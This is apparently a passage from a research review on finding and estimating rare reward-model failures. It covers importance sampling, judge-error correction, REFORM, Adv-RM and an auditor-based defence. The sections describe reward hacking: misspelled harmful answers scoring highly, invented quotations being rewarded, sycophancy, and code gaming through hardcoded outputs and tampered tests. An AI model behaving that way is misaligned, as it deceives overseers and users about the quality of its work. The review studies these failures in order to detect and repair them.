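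### Estimating events too rare to sample

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for this by giving each draw x the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution of interest and q is the sampler's distribution. For example, suppose an exploit has probability 1 in 10,000 under the policy and 1 in 10 under the sampler. Among 300 draws, about 30 are the exploit. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 30 × 0.001/300, which is 1 in 10,000.

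For a tilted sample, the weight is proportional to exp(−r(x)/β), so the same labeled answers can estimate both how common failures are now and how common they would be after ideal training.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one to four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 model calls, so ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

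One of their importance samplers uses MCMC to draw from a tilted distribution, with the model's score for the target token as the reward. They compared it with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The main one splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real activations into more than four billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

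Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one example of the event. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A reward model could in principle have an exploit that is similarly hard to find.

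Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models again and found that the raw importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu propose a splitting method, which treats a one-in-a-billion event as, say, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Its estimates centered closer to the truth but varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing a method based on which kind of error is worse, so extrapolation may be the better choice if missing a dangerous failure is worse than a false alarm.

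Other successors study full answers from chatbots. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely tokens, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The researchers also estimated the probability of a harmful answer by altering the model's activations to make it less safe, sampling from this version and reweighting the answers. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

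Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They measure the probability that each query produces a bad output, then use extreme value theory to fit a curve to the ten highest, in which −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has −log p = 8 (a probability of 0.03%) and the worst of 1,000 has 4 (1.8%), the forecast for 10,000 is 2, or 14%.

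When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. However, the test queries and the later queries came from the same distribution. Training a policy changes the distribution of its answers, so a forecast for the untrained policy may not hold for long. None of these studies estimated how often a reward model accepts bad answers.

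### Who labels the samples?

All these estimates assume that the labels are right. Liu and colleagues had two people label the same inputs in six neighboring bins. The average precision of the bins ranged from 0.19 to 0.26, and the spread between annotators ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, so disagreement might explain much of the apparent difference between bins. Two annotators can also disagree about individual inputs and still give a bin the same average.

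A language model can label far more samples than people can, and there is a standard correction for its mistakes. Let θ be the true share of bad answers. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its specificity q₀ is the share of good answers that it passes. The share it flags overall is:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true share:

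θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The formula dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, along with a confidence interval that accounts for errors in q₀ and q₁.

Allowing for the judge's errors matters a lot when failures are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs with known labels. Suppose a judge of this quality flags 5% of a reward model's accepted answers as bad. The corrected estimate is 2.1%. But the specificity was estimated from only 94 cases, with three mistakes, so the judge's false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The corrected estimate is 5% at the low end of that range and zero at the high end, so such a judge can't show whether the failure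 rate is below 1%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. One alternative in the paper takes the failure rate in a small human-labeled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on the large and small samples. The size of the adjustment depends on how informative the judge is.

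When failures are very rare, even an excellent judge can give misleading results. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, then 63% of prompts will seem to produce at least one failure in 10,000 tries. People can correct these errors with fairly little work by reading the flagged answers. Failures the judge misses are much harder to find, because they are mixed in with thousands of good answers.

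The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new samples as on the ones used to calibrate it. This is risky for samples chosen for their high reward model scores, because the judge may share some of the reward model's blind spots. Suppose 10% of these samples are bad, and the judge caught 90% of bad answers during calibration but catches only 40% of them here. It flags 4% of the samples, and the correction raises the estimate only to 4.4%. More samples would make the developer more confident in the wrong number. The calibration labels should therefore come from the high-scoring samples.

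There is good evidence that language models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and suggests that switching to a different architecture may not prevent this.

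A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models that grade against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or unstated grading conventions. The human raters disagreed with each other on some items, so a few of the shared errors may be problems with the human labels.

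Human labelers can share the reward model's blind spots, since the model learned from human comparisons. If the original labelers preferred confident wrong answers because they had no time to check the facts, new labelers working at the same speed will probably approve the same answers. The new labelers need something the original ones lacked, such as more time, an answer key or the ability to run the code.

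Some shared errors can be detected without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of claims that can't both be true. If two AI overseers each accept both claims, they share at least one error. A developer could try this on a reward model by writing contradictory answers to the same factual question and checking whether both score above the threshold. This only catches inconsistent mistakes, so a reward model that always prefers the same wrong answer would pass.

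## What has generated behavior shown about reward models?

Reward models are harder to inspect than image classifiers because someone has to read an answer, and often check its facts, to judge whether it deserves its score. Researchers who generate inputs for reward models have therefore mostly looked for mistakes to fix and have rarely tried to estimate how common those mistakes are.

### Asking people about imagined behavior

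*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the idea, called ReQueST. The method is for agents that act in environments where trying a bad action can be dangerous. It generates a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the model. An agent acts on the model's scores only after that.

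To imagine trajectories without acting them out, ReQueST first learns how likely each trajectory τ is, using data from a policy that acts at random. It then searches for the trajectory that maximizes:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The second term favors realistic trajectories, and λ sets how much realism counts. J determines what kind of trajectory to look for, and ReQueST uses four versions of it:

- Uncertainty: how much several copies of the reward model, trained from different random starting points, disagree about the trajectory.
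- High reward: the total predicted reward, to find behavior that the reward model overrates.
- Low reward: the negative of that total, to find unsafe behavior and confirm that the reward model recognizes it.
- Novelty: the average distance from trajectories that already have labels.

When J is the predicted reward, the search finds the single most likely trajectory under the tilted distribution with β = λ, because the expression above is λ times the logarithm of p(τ) · exp(J(τ)/λ). Since a query is the peak of that distribution rather than a random draw from it, it can expose a mistake but not show how common the mistake is. Reddy and colleagues mention feature visualization as one inspiration for this approach.

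The clearest results come from a navigation task on a square map with a goal and a trap. During training the agent starts in the lower left corner and rarely gets near the trap in the upper right. In the test it starts close to the trap. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines collected feedback only on trajectories that an agent had produced in the training environment. Their reward models classified none of the unsafe states as unsafe, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

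ReQueST also revealed a reward hack in this task before any agent could exploit it. The reward model initially learned from a few demonstrations, in which the agent moved up and to the right until it reached the goal. It generalized wrongly from these, assigning high reward to continuing past the goal in the same direction. The first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner of the map, well past the goal. After the user labeled them as neutral, the high-reward queries moved into the goal region.

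The navigation task was easy for ReQueST, however. The baselines could hardly reach the trap, whereas each ReQueST query, with λ set to 0, was a single step from the starting point to any position on the two-dimensional map. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. The labels were always right because they came from a program that knew the true rewards, not from a human user. The results cover only three random seeds.

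A comparison with random draws from the generator is more informative, because random draws can reach the trap too. ReQueST needed fewer labels than random draws in the navigation task and in a task with handwritten digits, and it produced a clearly better driver in a car racing game. This suggests that directing the queries helps, but not that high-reward queries matter most. Leaving the high-reward queries out of the navigation task did no harm, so the other three kinds were apparently enough to correct the mistake. Leaving out the uncertainty queries made the results worse. In the racing game, the low-reward queries mattered most, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the training data.

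The best value of λ also varied. In the racing game, the queries were incomprehensible unless Reddy and colleagues restricted them to what their model of the game predicted would happen, which is equivalent to an infinite λ. In both tasks with high-reward queries, λ ended up either zero or infinite, so there is little evidence about how to balance realism against reward when looking for reward hacks.

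*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the generator. One contractor then watched short generated clips and drew a curve for each one, rating the agent's situation at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions and took 8 hours. The other 200, half with the highest predicted reward and half with the lowest, took 2 hours.

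The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Contractors caused most of the remaining falls while exploring. The comparison shows that people can label generated behavior well enough to train a useful reward model, but not how much the 200 directed clips contributed, since standard reinforcement learning differs from the method in many other ways.

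### Scoring every one-word answer

ReQueST could use any point on a map as a query because the map had only two dimensions. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a one-token answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

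This is the one case where researchers can list every answer a reward model would accept, at any threshold. They don't need a sampler, so they can't miss any of these answers, and they can count how many answers receive each score. For all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher.

The rankings differed a lot between models, even between models from the same developer. One 2-billion-parameter model put "LOVE" first and gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer put "freedom" first. The smaller model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the larger one gave them mostly to fragments of code.

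Asking for the best thing ever has no correct answer, so even a complete list of accepted answers doesn't show which ones deserve their scores. Christian and colleagues got some evidence by also asking for the worst thing ever. Some tokens scored highly on both questions. "Depends" is a defensible way to avoid answering either question, but "sonder" can hardly be both the best and the worst thing, so at least one of its high scores is wrong.

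Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The researchers had the models score more than 7,000 of these items as answers to a similar question. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. If we ignore ties, a model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models agreed on about 78%. One model's top answer was "Sports bra". The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320.

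Some of the largest differences would concern developers. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. In the one-word test, the 3-billion-parameter model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of all tokens. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear mostly in harmful or rejected answers in the training data, so the models learn to penalize the terms themselves. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in the rankings.

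More common words also tended to score higher, in all ten models when the question was about the best thing and in seven when it was about the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the result for "best". After adjusting for how positive each word is, the effect appeared in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst".

One explanation is that reward models inherit habits from the language models they are built on. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every token again with ten leading reward models and found consistent differences in values between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma. They found related differences in the probabilities that the base models assign to words. They also trained reward models on different base models, keeping the source and amount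 of preference data constant, and found that the differences persisted. Developers who check one reward model against another should therefore choose models with different bases.

It is unclear how much one-word answers reveal about longer ones. Even the smaller vocabulary allows 16 billion two-token answers, so scoring every possible answer is impractical beyond one token. Christian and colleagues used an optimizer to search for longer high-scoring answers and found mostly ungrammatical text. They did not train a policy on any of the reward models, so they could not say which of these oddities would affect a chatbot.

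### Steering a generator towards wrong scores

For longer answers, researchers need a generator, and unless they already know roughly how good its answers are, someone has to read them all. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, address this with two generators. They train one on human preferences, so its answers mostly deserve high scores, and the other on the same preferences reversed, so its answers mostly deserve low scores. Their method, REFORM, then uses the reward model to steer each generator towards answers that receive the wrong score.

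To find a bad answer with a high score, it works as follows:

1. The reversed generator lists its five most likely next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each of the five tokens added.
3. REFORM adds the token with the highest value of r + α log q, where r is that score, q is the generator's probability for the token, and α sets how much fluency counts.
4. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

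To find a good answer with a low score, REFORM uses the ordinary generator and looks for low scores instead, again adjusting for fluency. REFORM doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what the reward model might get wrong.

The third step resembles ReQueST's formula, applied one token at a time. Because REFORM always takes the best of the five tokens, the finished answers are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate a failure rate. REFORM also depends on scores for unfinished answers, which reward models don't learn to give. Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier experiments in which such scores worked well enough.

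The researchers tested REFORM on two datasets of human preferences, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless and PKU BeaverTails, with reward models and generators based on Mistral 7B. For each of 512 test pairs per dataset, they generated a new version of the preferred answer and of the rejected one. REFORM succeeded if the new preferred answer scored below the original rejected answer, or if the new rejected answer scored above the original preferred one. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 judged whether each new answer was about as harmful as the original. One baseline made random changes to the answers, and the other asked a language model to change attributes from a prepared list.

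REFORM was clearly better at finding good answers with low scores, which the baselines mostly failed to find. It had no clear advantage at finding bad answers with high scores, because the baselines found those too. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the limit of five tokens per step. With ten or more tokens per step, REFORM found more bad answers with high scores, but they were less readable.

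This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for reward hacks, because policies exploit bad answers with high scores. A good answer with a low score lies outside the accepted set, and it hurts training only if the policy has no similar good answer that scores better. In one example, a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with odd capitals and misspellings throughout, scored −1.2, while a harmful answer scored 2.1. If ordinary refusals score well, a policy can learn to write those instead.

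REFORM did find some overrated answers. When a user asked how to steal someone's personal data, a harmful answer full of misspellings scored 6.0, while the two original answers, also harmful, scored 3.4 and 2.8. This example is more worrying than the underrated refusal because a policy could easily learn to misspell harmful answers. Other methods, such as Adv-RM, search specifically for overrated answers.

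Two details of the experiment make the results harder to interpret. The judges compared only how harmful the answers were, so some of the "good" answers, such as the garbled refusal, may have deserved part of their low score for poor writing. The reward models were also weak, ranking only 63% and 69% of the test pairs correctly, so mistakes were probably easier to find in them than in a leading reward model.

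Pathmanathan and Huang also used the generated answers to repair the reward models. They took the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, generated new versions of both answers, and kept the ones with wrong scores. For Helpful-Harmless, this added about 4,250 pairs to the original 42,537, whereas another method, RRM, expands the same dataset to 340,296. A reward model trained from scratch on the original and added pairs was nearly as accurate as before, at 62.7% instead of 63.3%. On BeaverTails, retraining from scratch lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 67.0%, but just fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs lowered it to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

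The retrained models were generally more robust when another language model padded answers, repeated phrases or misspelled words, though not when it added capitals. But by the paper's formula, this test alters only the preferred answer in each pair, so it measures how often good answers lose points, not whether bad answers can gain them. Policies trained with the retrained reward models gave responses that were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful, which is better evidence that the retraining was useful.

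### From examples to named biases

A bad answer with a high score doesn't reveal what raised the score. The misspelled answer about personal data might have scored well because of its misspellings, its confident tone or the names of security products. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds failures but not the reasons for them.

To find out why a reward model favors an answer, researchers usually make a counterfactual edit, in which they change only one property of the answer and score it again. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1-mini answered 1,000 prompts twice, once with the keyword "AI" and once without it. The answers with the keyword scored 5.84 on average, compared with 5.23 for those without it, and scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. Three reward models designed to be more robust also favored the keyword, one of them in 96.8% of pairs.

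Such a test is easy to run once someone suspects a bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate the suspicion as well:

1. Several language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads them and suggests features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. A rewriting model produces versions of the answers with and without each feature. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which one is better.
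3. The program keeps the features that most increase the score and that the judge most dislikes. A language model proposes variations on these, and the cycle repeats.
4. The researchers test the surviving features on new prompts, using rewriting models from three different companies.

A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but the judge prefers the version without it more than half the time. Requiring three rewriting models reduces the risk that the score responds to some other change that one of them tends to make.

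The target reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Of 17 candidate biases tested on a final set of unseen prompts, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words, which appeared on questions about politics. The search found it largely by luck, after a typo in one sampled answer led a language model to suggest typos as a feature. Typos lowered the score by 0.40 and repeated words by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. The final version, triple spaces, raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred it in only 3% of pairs.

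Another bias is more likely to cause harm. On questions about made-up events, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with an unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. The researchers then tested invented details in general. Adding plausible false details raised the average score by 2.52 points, although the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time. Training on such a reward model could teach a chatbot to invent evidence.

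Some biases appeared only for certain prompts. Across a broad mix of prompts, turning text into a list had almost no effect on the score, but for how-to questions it added 2.3 points. A developer who tested only the broad mix would have missed this preference for lists.

The judge's verdict is debatable for some of the ten. For example, when a user wanted agreement with a conspiracy theory, the reward model favored responses that suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. Many people would probably agree with the reward model. The researchers checked the candidates by hand and kept only those that seemed undesirable, but they didn't measure how often people would agree with the judge.

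Strong reward models also have better-known biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the rankings, and found that they still favored long, sycophantic and overconfident answers. It also found newer biases involving particular writing styles and the order of the answer options.

### Do the explanations hold up?

A plausible explanation for a high score can easily be wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had a language model explain why one of two answers to the same prompt scored higher. They then tested each explanation by adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.

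RewardExplainer is a small language model trained to pass this test. It first learns to imitate explanations from GPT-4o. It then suggests several explanations for each training pair, and further training favors those that pass both tests over those that don't. The table shows its results on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each, for a reward model called FsfairX:

| Source of the explanation | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both |
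|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from a fixed list | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer, imitation only | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| RewardExplainer, fully trained | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The explainer in the table has 4 billion parameters. Across three reward models and three sizes of explainer, explanations from the fully trained versions passed both tests between 38% and 48% of the time. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, explanations would pass both tests 25% of the time. Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. Someone who reads a few hundred high-scoring answers and writes down what they have in common should also expect to be wrong quite often.

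He and colleagues also used the method to look for reward hacks. In 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six patterns that raise the score without improving the answer. These include restating the user's details, adding uses that nobody asked about, and giving precise-looking figures for uncertainty. However, 50 pairs is a small sample, and a pattern that affects one pair in 100 would be absent from it 61% of the time.

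They then tried to remove these biases. They took pairs from a preference dataset, added one of the patterns to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, gave these results:

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
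|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Targeted data worked best for all three reward models, but ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Without ordinary data as a control, the whole improvement would have been attributed to targeting the named biases. Targeted data had a larger advantage on a second benchmark, which tests for biased judgments. FsfairX's score there rose from 62.6 to 70.4 with targeted data and to 65.1 with ordinary data. General accuracy rose or fell by less than two points.

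### Patterns in the data and patterns in the model

A developer could also look for biases in the preference data, such as a link between length and preference, without sampling from the reward model. But a pattern in the training data doesn't always end up in the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this with small text classifiers.

UNMASK asks a language model to suggest surface patterns and write each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. It runs these programs on thousands of training examples and keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits examples to try to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and UNMASK measures how much the classifier's output changes. People checked 100 of these edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

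The main test used classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK found ten patterns in the training data, such as sentences sharing many words when one follows from the other. The edits confirmed that BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second, although it had one of the stronger links to a label in the data, with an odds ratio of 10.

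On film reviews, UNMASK found words strongly linked to positive or negative labels, but the edits showed no reliance on any of the 13 patterns that were common enough to test. This is probably compatible with the OmniInput experiments, in which a sentiment classifier gave high scores to strings of positive words. An edit that removes "brilliant" from a positive review has to keep the review positive, so it will usually put in another positive word, and a classifier that relies only on positive words will give the edited review nearly the same score. Edits that preserve the right answer therefore can't test for a shortcut this closely tied to it.

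Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of UNMASK on the preference pairs in RewardBench 2. In the safety category, the odds of being the preferred answer were 161 times higher for apologetic refusals than for other answers. In the category for precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical checks. The study did not test a reward model on these patterns, so the results describe the benchmark's data, not the behavior of any reward model. A reward model could rank the safety pairs well simply by favoring apologies, but testing whether one does would require edits like those used for BERT.

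Writing patterns as code helps with sampling because a program can check 30,000 answers for a pattern in seconds. A developer who has confirmed a bias with edits could count how often it appears in a large sample from the untrained policy and estimate how common it would become after tilting. This would work for triple spaces or apologetic openings, but not for invented quotations, because no short piece of code can tell whether an official really said something.

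## Does adversarial optimization find more?

Most of the methods so far generate answers and then check which ones deserve their scores. Adversarial optimization searches directly for the highest undeserved score it can reach, and a single bad answer with a high score counts as a success. A sampler is meant to return a representative sample of the answers the reward model accepts, so even a perfect sampler may return no bad answers if they are rare.

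Sampling and adversarial optimization overlap in practice. Adversarial optimization often means training a language model, the attacker, to maximize a score s(x) that should be high when an answer's reward is undeserved. If this training includes a KL penalty with weight β, the ideal attacker draws from a tilted distribution with s in place of the reward model's score. When β is large, the attacker samples answers with some preference for high s, and as β approaches zero, it produces only the answer with the highest s.

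The hard part is defining s, because a high score doesn't show whether an answer deserves it. This is easier for step-by-step reasoning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a game between a generator and a process reward model, which judges individual steps of a solution. The generator changes a correct step to make it wrong, so the reward model has made a mistake if it still accepts the step. Open-ended answers rarely have a correct version to start from. Pathmanathan and Huang got bad answers from a generator trained on reversed preferences, and other researchers have looked for signs of low quality that an attacker can optimize directly.

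### Using a second reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement between two reward models as the sign. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to maximize:

- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T
- R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the target reward model's score and R₂ is a second reward model's score, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold T is the target's average score for the untrained policy's answers to the same prompt. C is a penalty large enough that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

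The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. At λ = 10, an answer that scores 3 on the target and 2 on the second model gets a reward of −17, while one that scores 0.5 and −2 gets 20.5. Once an answer passes the threshold, its exact target score has little effect on the reward. In effect, Adv-RM searches the accepted set for the answers that the second model scores lowest, and those answers may score far below the target's maximum.

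Disagreement between reward models is a good sign of low quality only when it is large. The researchers trained two reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds and used a larger "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary answers from the untrained policy and −0.70 for Adv-RM's answers. The researchers therefore kept only answers whose disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.

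An attack succeeded if the target ranked the attacker's answer above another answer to the same prompt and the gold model ranked it below. By a stricter definition, the attacker's answer had to score above average on the target and about two standard deviations below average on the gold model. These are the results for 128 training prompts:

| Source of the answers | Success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
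| Policy trained for three times the best number of steps | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Swapping words for synonyms | 9.6% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% |

In an ablation, strict success fell to 16% once the two reward models had equal weight and to zero once the threshold was gone.

The over-optimized policy did so poorly because it often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. It was optimized only for high scores, with no pressure to make the answers bad, so it is closer to a tilted sample at a small β. The 8% and the 99% are compatible because, in this set-up, answers with very high scores were usually decent, but nearly every prompt also had a bad answer that scored above average.

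Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. Human judges, who rated 50 samples per method, found success rates of 100% for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. Over-optimized policies reached only 18% to 24%. An AI judge, Llama 405B, agreed with the human judges on two of the models but confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that adversarial answers may fool AI judges too. The 70-billion-parameter model is also built on a Llama model, so the judge may make some of the same mistakes.

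Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another.

### What retraining achieved

To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and labeled the ordinary answer as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

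Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they began to hack it. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the best quality a policy reached also rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality didn't fall after reaching its peak, so a developer has less need to stop training at exactly the right time.

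The attack fails after two rounds, but this is only weak evidence that few bad answers with high scores remain. Adv-RM searches for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any mistake they both make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect the attacks were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them.

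### Reading the reward model's activations

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look inside the reward model for signs that a score is undeserved. They keep the reward model fixed and train two networks against each other. The Auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's activations just before the final score and outputs A, the estimated probability that the answer is genuine rather than an exploit. The Hacker is a language model that learns to produce answers that score highly and that the Auditor rates as genuine. Its objective is the average of r(x) + 0.5 log A(x), where r(x) is the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty with weight 0.1 that keeps its answers close to ordinary language.

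To train the Auditor, the researchers need examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are answers that people preferred in the original data and that also pass a check specific to the task. Choosing the exploits is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. The researchers rank these answers by a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. C compares the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred answer in activation space with the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An answer is suspicious if G is high and C is low, meaning that it gains a lot of reward by moving in a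 different direction from the preferred answer.

The Auditor uses information that is lost in the reward model's final score. In a test with 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's outputs averaged 0.89 and 0.21. GPT-4, which saw only the text, separated the groups less clearly, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

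The Hacker's method is close to sampling, because the KL penalty makes the ideal Hacker write each answer with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(10r(x)) · A(x)⁵. To appear as often as a genuine answer with A = 0.89 that is equally likely under p, an exploit with A = 0.21 would need to score 0.72 points more. The objective doesn't require the answer to be bad, so a high-scoring genuine answer also satisfies it. In the experiments, 71% of the answers the Hacker found were verified exploits.

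In the second stage, developers train an ordinary policy with the reward r(x) · A(x)^γ, where γ is 2 or 3. With these settings, genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. This only works if the scores are positive, because shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user objects), on length, and on code gaming, which includes hardcoding outputs and tampering with tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

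| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward multiplied by the Auditor's output | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The policy trained with the Auditor scored almost as high on helpfulness as the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (78.6 versus 79.2), and it solved slightly more programming problems.

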